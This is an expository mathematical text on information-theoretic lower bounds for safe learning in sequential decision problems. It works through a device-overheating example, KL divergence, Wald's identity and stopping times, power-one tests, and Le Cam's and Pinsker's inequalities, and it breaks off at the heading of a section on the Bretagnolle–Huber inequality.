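# Information-theoretic lower bounds on safe learning in sequential decisions

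## The problem and the concepts it needs

Safe learning in sequential decisions concerns learners that act repeatedly in a world they only partly know, improve as data come in, and must avoid certain harms throughout, including in the early rounds when they know least. Examples include a controller running a machine of unknown condition and a doctor adjusting the dose of an unfamiliar drug. An information-theoretic lower bound in this field is a proof that no learning rule that meets the safety requirement can reach a certain level of performance. All such proofs rely on the fact that a learner that must stay safe can only use evidence from actions that are safe in every world it still considers possible, and those actions may produce very little evidence. Information theory can be used to measure how much evidence they produce and to calculate the resulting loss of reward.

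Much of the theory of adaptive control (controllers that adjust themselves while running) avoids the difficulty, usually by assuming persistent excitation, which means that ordinary safe operation keeps producing data that separate any two models calling for different decisions. Under that assumption, only the speed of learning remains to be determined. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) asks the prior question of whether the safety constraints permit any experiment that would produce such data. The paper's simplest example is a device that can overheat.

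### A device that may be worn

A controller runs the device for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it picks a command $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $u_t$. The command also uses up thermal headroom, the margin left before the device overheats. Headroom starts at 2, must never drop below zero, and changes by

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \theta u_t^2 .$$

The number $\theta$ stands for wear: 0 for a healthy device, 1 for a worn one. The controller does not know which it has, and there is no gauge for the headroom. After each command it gets one noisy sensor reading,

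$$y_t = \theta u_t + \xi_t ,$$

where the noise $\xi_t$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the device is known to be healthy, the best plan is to run it at full command in every round, for a total reward of $T$. A worn device run at full command overheats in the third round. The best plan for a worn device is to use the same command, $u_t = \sqrt{2/T}$, in every round, which earns the most reward possible while keeping the sum of the squared commands at or below 2. The total reward is then $\sqrt{2T}$. Over 1,000 rounds, the healthy device earns 1,000 units and the worn one earns 44.7. A controller that follows the worn-device plan for the whole run gives up 955 units if the device is healthy.

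So the controller should gather some evidence about the device's condition before running it hard. It gets none by waiting, because at $u = 0$ both devices produce pure noise, and none from the reward, which equals $u$ in both cases. With a positive command the average readings differ by $u$, which is detectable against noise of size 1 only if $u$ is large or the controller repeats the probe many times. But a probe of size $u$ uses $u^2$ of a worn device's headroom and yields evidence proportional to $u^2$, so smaller probes use just as much headroom to get the same evidence. For example, a hundred probes at a tenth of full command use the same headroom and give the same evidence as one probe at full command.

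Suppose the controller uses the whole margin to test whether the device is worn. It runs two rounds at full command and adds the two readings. The sum averages 2 for a worn device and 0 for a healthy one, so the controller declares the device worn if the sum is above 1. It is wrong about 24% of the time for either kind of device. A third round at full command would reduce the error rate, but it would cause the accident if the device is worn.

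### Environments, policies and what "safe" requires

An *environment* is one possible version of the world. It fixes how observations, rewards and safety depend on actions. The device has two, $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$; in general $\Theta_0$ denotes the set of environments that the learner considers possible at the start. The *history* before round $t$,

$$H_{t-1} = (u_1, y_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, y_{t-1}),$$

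holds everything the learner has seen. A *policy* $\pi$ is the learner's rule for choosing each action from the history, possibly with some randomness of its own.

A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over whole runs. The same policy gives one distribution on a healthy device and another on a worn one, and the learner can tell the devices apart only by how these distributions differ in the part of the run it can see. It cannot see the headroom, so a run can become unsafe without the learner noticing. Saligrama therefore computes safety probabilities on the full physical run and evidence on the visible record only.

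*Uniform chance safety* is the requirement that one policy violates safety with probability at most $\eta$ in every environment considered possible at the start:

$$\mathbb{P}_\theta^\pi(\text{a violation in any of the } T \text{ rounds}) \le \eta \qquad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta_0 .$$

The allowance $\eta$ applies to the whole run. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives hard safety, and Saligrama mostly works with $\eta = T^{-2}$, which is one in a million for 1,000 rounds. The requirement must hold in every environment because someone must certify the policy before anyone knows the true environment.

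The guarantee is uniform, but the policy's behaviour can depend on the data to any extent. For example, a policy can keep its commands small enough to protect a worn device while it tracks a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the readings so far are on a healthy device than on a worn one. If the ratio ever reaches $1/\eta$, the policy switches to full command. On a worn device, the ratio starts at 1 and is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Ville's inequality, a standard bound on how high a non-negative martingale can climb, implies that the ratio ever reaches $1/\eta$ with probability at most $\eta$. The policy therefore satisfies the requirement on both devices from the outset, while still being able to treat them differently depending on the readings.

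They may never do so. The switch requires the log-ratio to rise by 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, and a reading at full command from a healthy device raises it by 0.5 on average. The switch would therefore take about 28 such readings, but a worn device can withstand only two.

### Regret against a safe oracle

Write $J_T(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$. The *safe oracle* is the best safe policy for someone who knows the true environment, and its value $J_T^\star(\theta)$ is the largest expected reward among policies that are safe, at the same level $\eta$, in that one environment. *Oracle regret* is the difference:

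$$R_T(\pi;\theta) = J_T^\star(\theta) - J_T(\pi;\theta).$$

For a uniformly safe policy it is never negative, because that policy is among those the oracle could have used.

The oracle's value is 1,000 on the healthy device and slightly more than 44.7 on the worn one. The small excess arises because the oracle also has the risk allowance $\eta$, so it can ignore safety in one run out of a million, which adds about a thousandth of a unit. This is negligible here, but $\eta$ should be kept small because with a large allowance, part of the benchmark's value would come from taking unsafe risks.

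Regret is a more demanding standard than worst-case reward. A controller that treats every device as worn collects 44.7 units whatever the device's condition, which is (up to the sliver) the highest reward anyone can guarantee, so by the worst-case standard it has nothing left to learn. But its regret on a healthy device is 955 out of 1,000, and that fraction approaches 1 as $T$ grows. Learning theorists usually count a learner as successful when its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

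### A lower bound is a statement about every policy

The two-round trial does even worse under the one-in-a-million rule. To make mistaken clearances of a worn device that rare, the controller must require readings so low that it clears a healthy device in only about 4 of 10,000 runs. In the other runs it has used up the margin, sits idle from round three on, and ends with 2 units, while permanent caution earns over twenty times as much.

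That shows only that one plan fails. Another plan might spread its probes over 500 rounds, or increase their size while the readings look encouraging. A lower bound has to hold for every possible plan, including those nobody has thought of.

Another of Saligrama's examples shows that one controller's failure does not prove a task impossible. A vehicle with unknown braking efficiency repeatedly approaches a wall, choosing its entry speed each time and measuring its deceleration. A controller that treats the average of its measurements as the truth enters too fast with probability one half, and more data reduce the size of the overshoot but not its probability. A controller that instead uses the lower end of a confidence interval meets the safety requirement, and its regret grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T \log T}$. This is possible because every cautious approach to the wall yields a new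 measurement and uses up nothing.

In a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of learning by trial, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. Koehler (2026), in a set of course lectures titled *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, proves that for any algorithm there is some instance on which the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least $c\sqrt{KT}$, with the same constant $c$ for all algorithms. The instance depends on the algorithm. No single instance is hard for every algorithm, since a policy that always pulls arm 3 has no regret where arm 3 is best. An ordinary bandit learner can therefore accept bad results in one environment in exchange for good results in another.

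Uniform chance safety does not allow a learner to make that trade, overheating many worn devices to get high reward on healthy ones. A proof of a lower bound for safe learning can therefore use the healthy device, chosen in advance, as the case where every permitted policy loses reward.

### Measuring evidence

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the same data in two environments, with densities $p$ and $q$. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951) is the expected log-likelihood ratio when the data really come from $P$:

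$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\log \frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Koehler motivates it through data compression, as the extra message length needed to encode data from $P$ with a code built for $Q$. For lower bounds, it is more useful to think of it as the average evidence the data give for $P$ against $Q$ when $P$ is true.

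For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ there is a short formula:

$$D\big(\mathcal N(\mu_1,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,\sigma^2)\big) = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For the device, the two means are 0 and $u$, and $\sigma = 1$, so one reading provides $u^2/2$ nats of information. At full command, this is half a nat.

The order of the arguments in the divergence matters in general, although not for normal distributions with equal variance. For example, a warning light might never come on in a healthy device and come on half the time in a worn one. If the device is worn, a single flash proves it, and the divergence of worn from healthy is infinite. If the device is healthy, each round without a flash only doubles the odds that it is healthy, and the divergence of healthy from worn is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. Safe learners are mostly in the second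 position because they want to establish that a danger is absent, so the relevant divergence is the one with expectations taken in the benign environment.

*Total variation* measures the separation between two distributions directly in probabilities. It is the largest gap that any event can show:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| .$$

Any test that decides between $P$ and $Q$ has two error probabilities, and their sum is at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. For one full-command reading, the total variation is 0.38, and the best balanced test puts its threshold at 0.5 and errs 31% of the time on either device. Total variation relates more directly to the error probabilities, but unlike KL divergence, it does not add up neatly from round to round. The proofs therefore use KL divergence and convert to error probabilities at the end.

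What makes the translation possible is the *data-processing inequality*: no event can separate two laws better than the full data do. Take an event $A$ that the data determine, with probability $a = P(A)$ in one environment and $b = Q(A)$ in the other. Then

$$a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\le\; D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The inequality holds because the full divergence equals the divergence of the yes-or-no answer plus the average divergence remaining given that answer, which cannot be negative. In the threshold test on a single reading, $a = 0.69$ and $b = 0.31$, so the left side is 0.31 nats. The full reading carried 0.5 nats, so reducing it to a yes-or-no answer discarded more than a third of the evidence.

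For safe learning, the relevant event in this inequality is the learner's bold decision. Its probability must be tiny in the dangerous environment for the learner to be safe, and large in the benign one for it to perform well. Under any decision rule, a gap that wide between the two probabilities requires a large divergence on the right-hand side.

### Stopping times

The amount of evidence also depends on when one stops counting. A controller that runs the device at full command for all 1,000 rounds gathers 500 nats, which is ample. But on a worn device, only the first two readings, which total one nat, arrive before the damaging command.

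A *stopping time* is a random time that the learner can recognise when it arrives, using only the information available then. For example, the first round with a reading above 3 is a stopping time, because the learner sees the reading in that round. The round just before it is not a stopping time, because recognising it requires the next reading.

In each round, the learner picks a command before seeing the reading. Past commands and the present one are enough to identify the first command that would exceed a worn device's headroom, so the learner can do this before the reading arrives. A valid count of the evidence behind that command must therefore stop before that round's reading.

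### The steps of a proof

With these concepts in place, a lower bound on safe learning takes five steps.

1. Choose two environments: a *target*, in which some bold action pays, and an *alternative*, in which the same action is unsafe.
2. Define the decisive event, that the learner takes the bold action, and use the safety requirement to limit its probability under the alternative.
3. Bound the KL divergence between the learner's records under target and alternative, stopped when it chooses that action, for every uniformly safe policy.
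4. Convert the divergence into an error probability: how often the learner must hold back even though the target is true.
5. Convert the holding back into lost reward relative to the safe oracle.

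## Adding up divergence to a random stopping time

The third step of the proof requires the KL divergence between two whole records, which may run to hundreds of rounds and end at a time that depends on the data. We can compute this divergence round by round because it is a sum with one term for each observation.

### The chain rule

Suppose the data come in two parts, first $X$ and then $Y$. The joint density is the density of $X$ times the density of $Y$ given $X$, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio splits into two logarithms. Averaging them under $P$ gives the chain rule:

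$$D(P_{XY}\,\|\,Q_{XY}) = D(P_X\,\|\,Q_X) + \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[D(P_{Y|X}\,\|\,Q_{Y|X})\big].$$

The values of $X$ in the last term come from $P$, so histories that are common under $Q$ but rare under $P$ get little weight.

A record of $n$ rounds is a longer chain of the same kind, in which each command is followed by a reading. Applying the rule at every link gives a set of terms for the readings and a set for the commands, and every term in the second set is zero.

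To see why, write out the probability of a full record in environment $\theta$:

$$p_\theta(H_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(u_t \mid H_{t-1})\; p_\theta(y_t \mid u_t).$$

The factor $\pi(u_t \mid H_{t-1})$ is the probability with which the policy picks $u_t$ after that history. It is the same function in both environments, because the learner does not know which one it is in. In the likelihood ratio these factors cancel, and only the readings remain:

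$$L_n = \log\frac{p(H_n)}{q(H_n)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(y_t \mid u_t)}{q(y_t \mid u_t)}.$$

If a reading also depends on earlier rounds, its density carries $H_{t-1}$ as a further condition, and the policy still cancels.

Someone who already has the readings learns nothing more about the device from the controller's commands, because the commands are determined by the readings and perhaps a coin toss. The commands do depend on the device's state through the readings, so someone who saw only the commands could infer a good deal from a sudden switch to full power.

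The cancellation requires the record to include everything through which the environment influences the learner. Suppose an operator eases off after hearing a rattle, but the record omits the rattle. The probability of easing off given the record then differs between a worn device and a healthy one, so the commands are themselves evidence about the device's condition and their probabilities no longer cancel. Adding the rattle to the record restores the cancellation.

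### Counting pulls

In a bandit, the learner picks an arm $a$ and gets an observation from $P_a$ in one environment or $Q_a$ in the other. Each pull of arm $a$ contributes $D(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)$ on average. Let $N_a(n)$ be the number of times the learner pulls arm $a$ in $n$ rounds. Then

$$D(P^n\,\|\,Q^n) = \sum_a \mathbb{E}_P[N_a(n)]\; D(P_a\,\|\,Q_a).$$

This is the divergence decomposition. An adaptive policy affects the divergence only through the expected counts, which makes it possible to prove results about every policy at once.

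Koehler uses it to prove the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound for ordinary bandits. In the first environment, all $K$ arms pay off half the time. The expected pulls add up to $T$, so the learner pulls some arm $j$ at most $T/K$ times on average. The second environment differs only in arm $j$, whose payoff probability is higher by $\varepsilon = \sqrt{K/(32T)}$. Each pull of arm $j$ yields at most $8\varepsilon^2$ nats, so the whole record yields at most a quarter of a nat, which is too little to distinguish the environments reliably. In at least 14% of runs in the second environment, the learner pulls arm $j$ no more than $4T/K$ times. With eight or more arms, it therefore loses $\varepsilon$ in at least half of the rounds in those runs.

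The expectation in the decomposition is taken under the first environment, so the order of the two environments can change the divergence a great deal. Suppose all readings have standard deviation 1, both arms have mean 0 under $P$, and arm 2 has mean 0.5 under $Q$. Each reading from arm 2 contributes 0.125 nats in either direction. But a sensible learner pulls arm 2 more often when it is the better arm, say 80 times under $Q$ and 8 times under $P$. The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is then 1 nat, and the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is 10. A lower bound for safe learning usually takes the target as the first environment, so it needs a cap on how often the learner pulls the informative arms when the target is the true environment.

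### Wald's identity

If the learner stops at a random time $\tau$, the log-likelihood ratio $L_\tau$ is a sum with a random number of terms. Abraham Wald, who founded sequential analysis in the 1940s, showed how to average such a sum. Let $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ be independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean, and let $\tau$ be a stopping time with $\mathbb{E}[\tau] < \infty$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} Z_t\right] = \mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\mathbb{E}[Z_1].$$

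To prove this, we write the sum as $\sum_{t\ge 1} Z_t \mathbf{1}\{\tau \ge t\}$, where term $t$ is nonzero only if round $t$ takes place. Whether round $t$ takes place depends only on the first $t-1$ draws, so this event is independent of $Z_t$. Each term therefore has expected value $\mathbb{E}[Z_1]\,\mathbb{P}(\tau \ge t)$, and these probabilities add up to $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. The finite expectation justifies swapping the sum and the average.

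The same argument works when the learner chooses its actions, because it picks the action for round $t$ before the reading arrives. The divergence between two records that stop at $\tau$ is

$$D(P^\tau\,\|\,Q^\tau) = \sum_a \mathbb{E}_P[N_a(\tau)]\; D(P_a\,\|\,Q_a).$$

A record that ends with an action whose outcome the learner has not yet seen has one term fewer.

The identity can fail if we drop any one of its conditions. Suppose a fair coin pays $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. A gambler who could stop just before the first tail would collect 1 on average from draws whose mean is 0, but that rule looks ahead, so it is not a stopping time. The first time the running total reaches $+1$ is a stopping time and is finite with probability one, but its expected value is infinite. The total is then always 1, while the identity would require it to average 0.

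In a safe-learning problem with a horizon of $T$ rounds, every stopping time is at most $T$, so the condition on $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ holds. Without a horizon, one can apply the identity to $\min(\tau, n)$ and let $n$ go to infinity. This works for divergences because every round adds a non-negative amount.

The remaining condition is absolute continuity, which means that any outcome possible under $P_a$ must also be possible under $Q_a$. If it fails, the divergence is infinite and the lower bound is rightly vacuous, because a single reading can rule out $Q$ for certain, as a flash of the warning light rules out a healthy device.

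### From counts to a bound on every test

The stopped divergence limits how differently any event can behave in the two environments. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, put this into a lemma that now underlies much of the field. Let $d(x,y)$ be the divergence between two biased coins with probabilities $x$ and $y$ of heads, as in the data-processing inequality. For every stopping time $\tau$ that is finite with probability one, and every event $E$ that the record up to $\tau$ determines,

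$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}_P[N_a(\tau)]\; D(P_a\,\|\,Q_a) \;\ge\; d\big(P(E),\,Q(E)\big).$$

The proof is a change of measure, a way of computing a probability in one environment by reweighting runs from the other. Each run has a weight of $e^{-L_\tau}$, so $Q(E)$ is the average under $P$ of $e^{-L_\tau}$ over the runs in $E$. The exponential function is convex, so replacing $L_\tau$ by its average within $E$ can only lower the result:

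$$Q(E) \ge P(E)\, e^{-\mathbb{E}_P[L_\tau \mid E]}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[L_\tau \mid E] \ge \log\frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}.$$

The same inequality holds for the complement of $E$. Weighting the two inequalities by $P(E)$ and $1 - P(E)$ and adding them gives $\mathbb{E}_P[L_\tau] \ge d(P(E), Q(E))$. By Wald's identity, the left side equals the sum over arms.

Kaufmann and colleagues assume that $P_a$ and $Q_a$ allow exactly the same outcomes, but the inequality requires only the one-directional condition above.

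Now take a test that must decide between $P$ and $Q$ with an error probability of at most $\delta$ in either case, where $\delta$ is below one half. Let $E$ be the event that the test decides for $P$. Its probability is at least $1-\delta$ under $P$ and at most $\delta$ under $Q$. If every observation carries $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ nats, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{d(1-\delta,\,\delta)}{D(P\,\|\,Q)} = \frac{(1-2\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{D(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

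### A worked case

Suppose the readings have standard deviation 1, with mean 0 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$, and the test may be wrong 1% of the time. Each reading carries 0.125 nats. The numerator is $0.98 \times \log 99 = 4.50$, so any such test needs at least 36 readings on average. (Kaufmann and colleagues mostly use the simpler numerator $\log(1/(2.4\delta))$, which would give only 30 here.)

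A test with a fixed sample size needs far more readings. It averages $n$ readings and compares the average with the midpoint, 0.25. The probability of error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $0.25\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 1% only at $n = 87$.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test comes close to the bound of 36. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, which changes by $0.125 - 0.5y$ after a reading of $y$. It stops and chooses $P$ when the total goes above $\log 99 = 4.60$, or $Q$ when it goes below $-4.60$. Every record that ends at the upper threshold is at least 99 times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$, so the probability of choosing $P$ is at most 1/99 as large when $Q$ is true as when $P$ is true. Because the two cases are symmetric, each error probability is at most 1%.

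Under $P$ the total climbs by 0.125 per reading on average, so it should take about 36 readings to reach the threshold. The actual average is closer to 38 or 39 because the total usually overshoots a little. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller expected sample size.

The sequential test saves readings because it can stop after 15 or 20 when the early ones happen to be clear. As $\delta$ shrinks, the fixed-sample test needs four times as many readings as the sequential one. But this comparison assumes that the tester knows both means exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues show that for two Gaussian arms with unknown means and known variances, the advantage disappears in the limit. In their simulations, algorithms that choose their own stopping time usually needed about twice as many samples on average as fixed-budget algorithms with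 the same error rate. The factor of four is therefore unreliable for estimating how long a safe learner must wait, since real learners rarely face two fully specified possibilities.

With several arms, the lemma bounds the number of pulls of each arm separately. Suppose a learner must find the best of three arms whose true means are 0.5, 0 and 0, and must be right 99% of the time on every bandit of this type. Raising the mean of either worse arm to just above 0.5 changes the correct answer, as does lowering the mean of the best arm to just below 0. Each change affects only one arm and produces a divergence of about 0.125 nats per pull of that arm, so the learner must pull each arm at least 36 times on average, or 108 times in total. If a safety constraint limits any arm to 10 expected pulls, the learner cannot meet the 99% requirement, however often it pulls the other two.

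### When the learner chooses its experiments

With only two environments, the best experiment is simply the one with the largest divergence. With more, a single experiment may leave some possibilities untested. Let $\theta(a)$ be the distribution of the observation from experiment $a$ in environment $\theta$, and let $w_a$ be the share of its time that the learner spends on that experiment. Applying the lemma to every environment $\theta'$ that calls for a different answer gives

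$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{d(1-\delta,\,\delta)}{\displaystyle\max_{w}\,\min_{\theta'}\sum_a w_a\, D\big(\theta(a)\,\|\,\theta'(a)\big)}.$$

The denominator is the rate at which the best mixture of experiments gathers evidence against the possibility hardest to exclude. For example, suppose a machine may have a fault in its pump or its valve, and each experiment checks one of them, yielding half a nat of evidence per trial. Checking only the pump would never rule out a valve fault. The best mixture is an even split, which gathers a quarter of a nat per round against each fault, so at $\delta = 0.01$ it takes at least 18 rounds on average to show that the machine is sound.

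The best mixture depends on the true environment, which the learner does not know. In his 1959 work on the sequential design of experiments, Herman Chernoff proposed that the learner act at each step as if the currently most likely hypothesis were true, and draw the next experiment from the mixture that is best for that hypothesis. In 2013 Naghshvar and Javidi studied the problem as active hypothesis testing, and Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli studied it as controlled sensing.

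Safety constraints shrink the set of mixtures the learner may use. If they rule out every experiment that separates the target from some dangerous environment, the denominator is zero and no amount of time is enough.

### Tests that need never stop

The tests described so far must reach a decision under either hypothesis, but a safe learner often doesn't have to. If the device is worn, the controller can stay cautious forever. It only has to ensure that it rarely switches to full command on a worn device and eventually switches on a healthy one.

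Statisticians call this a power-one test. The possibilities to be ruled out form a set $\mathcal{N}$, the null hypothesis. The test stops only to reject that set, and it must stop with probability at most $\alpha$ if the data come from any member of $\mathcal{N}$. If the data come from a distribution $P$ in the rival class, it must stop with probability one. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that every such test satisfies

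$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(P,\mathcal{N})}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(P,\mathcal{N}) = \inf_{Q\in\mathcal{N}} D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The denominator is the divergence from the member of the null that is hardest to distinguish from the truth. The proof applies the data-processing inequality to the event that the test ever stops. This event has probability 1 under $P$ and at most $\alpha$ under $Q$, and $d(1,\alpha) = \log(1/\alpha)$. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed but does not restrict the two classes. A version also holds for individual runs, so the limit on the average is not due to a few very long runs. As $\alpha$ shrinks through $e^{-n}$, the ratio of the stopping time to $\log(1/\alpha)$ almost surely does not settle below $1/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$.

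For the device, with $\alpha$ at one in a million, the bound is about 28 readings. The policy that waited for a likelihood ratio of a million needed roughly that many, so no other rule for reading the sensor could use appreciably fewer on average while keeping both guarantees.

A second cost appears when the truth can lie arbitrarily close to the null. Suppose the null consists of all normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and a mean of zero or less, and the true mean is a small positive number $\Delta$. A tester who knew $\Delta$ would need a number of readings proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. A tester who must be ready for every positive $\Delta$ needs more, of order

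$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta}.$$

R. H. Farrell proved this for one-parameter families in 1964, and Agrawal and colleagues extend it to much broader classes. In their argument, the test stops at least half the time within a certain window of sample sizes for each small $\Delta$. A change of measure then shows that it must also stop within that window with some probability when the mean is exactly zero, which is a false alarm. Windows for sufficiently different values of $\Delta$ do not overlap, so these false-alarm probabilities add up, and their total may not exceed the allowance $\alpha$. If the test were faster than the bound at too many scales of $\Delta$, the sum would exceed any $\alpha$.

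The result holds for sequences of distributions that approach the null "directly", meaning that one member of $\mathcal{N}$ stays nearly as hard to exclude as the hardest member throughout the sequence. For $\alpha < 1/2$, the test can beat the bound (with a suitable constant) only at a vanishing fraction of the scales in such a sequence.

Agrawal and colleagues give an example to show that some condition of this kind is necessary. Pair number $i$ consists of a fair coin and a slightly biased one, both with faces numbered $2i$ and $2i+1$ instead of heads and tails, so the first toss identifies the pair. The tester then has to distinguish between two known coins, which takes about $(\log(1/\alpha) + \log 2)/D$ tosses on average, where $D$ is the divergence for that pair. Extra tosses are needed only when many possible true distributions are close to the same member of the null.

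The double logarithm is small in practice. It is 1.9 for $\Delta = 0.001$ and 2.6 for $\Delta = 10^{-6}$. For a safe learner with a strict allowance, the term $\log(1/\alpha)$ usually matters much more.

### Detecting a change with one sensor at a time

A device may also start out healthy and wear out during the run. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, study a learner that watches for such a change but can use only one sensing action per round. Observations follow a known parameter $\theta_0$ until an unknown round, and an unknown parameter $\theta^*$ from then on. If no change ever happens, the learner may raise the alarm before round $m$ with probability at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ up to one tenth, and a change that is present from the first round, they prove that

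$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; \min\left\{\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}\log(1/\alpha)}{\max_a D\big(\theta^*(a)\,\|\,\theta_0(a)\big)},\; \frac{m}{2}\right\}.$$

The proof considers two cases, depending on how quickly the detector raises an alarm after a change. If it waits until round $m$ or later in at least half of the runs, its average delay is at least $m/2$. Otherwise, it raises an alarm before round $m$ at least half the time when there is a change, and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time when there isn't. This difference requires divergence of order $\log(1/\alpha)$, and each round adds at most as much divergence as the most informative action. If the change comes later, the same bound holds for the delay after the change, given that no alarm came before it. Readings from before the change add no divergence, since they have the same distribution whether or not a change is coming.

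The bound is useful mainly for showing how the delay scales. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a best action that contributes half a nat of divergence per round, the lower bound on the delay is less than half a round. Gopalan and colleagues also state a limiting form for very small $\alpha$ without the factor of one twentieth, and give an algorithm whose delay is within a factor of about eight of that limit.

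The bound also leaves out the time it takes to find the informative action. In their simulations, a change occurred at one of several locations, and the learner could check one location per round. With 10 locations, a detector given the location of the change took 30 rounds on average, and their algorithm took 112. With 25 locations, that detector took 31 rounds, their algorithm took 253, and random checking took 764. The lower bound depends only on the best action, so it does not grow with the number of locations. To reflect the search time, a bound would have to account for many possible changes at once.

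### A random time is not its mean

Wald's identity justifies replacing $n$ with $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ in the formula $nD$ for the divergence. Making the same substitution in other formulas derived for a fixed number of observations is a common mistake, and it can produce a false lower bound.

In the Gaussian example, the best balanced test with a fixed sample of 39 readings errs about 6% of the time. The sequential test averages no more than 39 readings and errs at most 1% of the time, so substituting the mean for the random time in the fixed-sample error would give a false lower bound of 6%. The substitution fails because the fixed-sample error is not a linear function of $n$, and the sequential test uses more readings in runs where the evidence is unclear. Inequalities between KL divergence and error probability, such as the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, remain valid under the substitution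 because they hold for any two distributions, including those of stopped records, and $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ enters them only through the divergence.

Meeting a correct bound on the mean number of readings is necessary for a test to be reliable, but not sufficient. A test that guesses immediately in 99% of runs and takes 3,600 readings in the rest also averages 36 readings, but it is wrong nearly half the time.

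The mistake can also make a learner look better than it is. A confidence interval designed for a fixed sample size has width of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the analyst may stop at any time, the intervals must be valid for all $n$ simultaneously. *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation* (Duchi and Haque, 2024) shows that they must then be wider, of order $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$ for infinitely many $n$. The proof turns estimation into an endless series of tests, each to determine the next digit of the unknown parameter. The chance of an error at test $k$ is at least about $\tfrac14 e^{-n_k\Delta_k/(1-\alpha)}$, where $n_k$ is the sample size and $\Delta_k$ is the divergence per observation. These error probabilities must have a finite sum over the whole series, so the sample sizes have to grow a little faster than a single test would require. A safety rule that computes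 an ordinary 95% interval after every reading, and acts the first time the interval looks favourable, therefore does not have a 5% error rate.

When a proof needs a fixed time, Markov's inequality provides one. The stopping time $\tau$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}[\tau]/\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so one can run the fixed-time argument at $\mathbb{E}[\tau]/\varepsilon$ and add $\varepsilon$ to the probability of error. This loses a constant factor in the time. Agrawal and colleagues use this method to set the upper end of the windows in their double-logarithm proof.

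## Turning divergence into error probability

An upper bound on the divergence between the two stopped records implies a lower bound on how often a learner with such a record must decide wrongly. Several valid inequalities give this lower bound, but for a safe learner their results can differ widely. With the same bound on the divergence, one inequality can give a failure probability of at least 18% and another at least 93%.

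### Le Cam's two-point bound

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the record in the two environments. A test picks $P$ if the record falls in some set $A$, and $Q$ otherwise. If $P$ is true, it errs with probability $1 - P(A)$. If $Q$ is true, it errs with probability $Q(A)$. The sum is

$$\big(1 - P(A)\big) + Q(A) = 1 - \big(P(A) - Q(A)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

because total variation is the largest gap that any event can show. This is the two-point bound of the statistician Lucien Le Cam. At least one of the two errors must be half the right-hand side or more.

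The test that picks whichever environment makes the record more probable attains equality. Its two error probabilities add up to $\int \min(p,q)$, the area under both density curves. For one full-command reading of the device, this area is 0.62, the sum of the two 31% errors found earlier.

The name "two-point" comes from replacing a class of environments with two of its members. A learner with a guarantee for the class has it for those two, so a lower bound for the pair holds for the class. The argument does not need independent observations, so $P$ and $Q$ can be distributions of the records that an adaptive policy produces up to a stopping time. But the total variation between such distributions is hard to compute, so we need an upper bound on it in terms of the divergence $D = D(P\,\|\,Q)$.

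### Pinsker's inequality

The best-known bound of this kind is Pinsker's inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

To prove that $D \ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, we first show that $d(a,b) \ge 2(a-b)^2$ for two coins with biases $a$ and $b$. We fix $b$ and treat the difference between the two sides as a function of $a$. The function and its slope are both zero at $a = b$. Its second derivative is $\frac{1}{a(1-a)} - 4$, which is never negative, so the function is convex and its minimum is zero. We then get the general bound by applying the data-processing inequality to the event whose probabilities under the two distributions differ most, since that difference is $\mathrm{TV}$.

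For one full-command reading, $D$ is 0.5 and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by 0.5, which is reasonably close to the true value of 0.38. The bound reaches 1 at $D = 2$, after only four full-command readings. Total variation can never exceed 1, so from that point on the inequality gives no information.

### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

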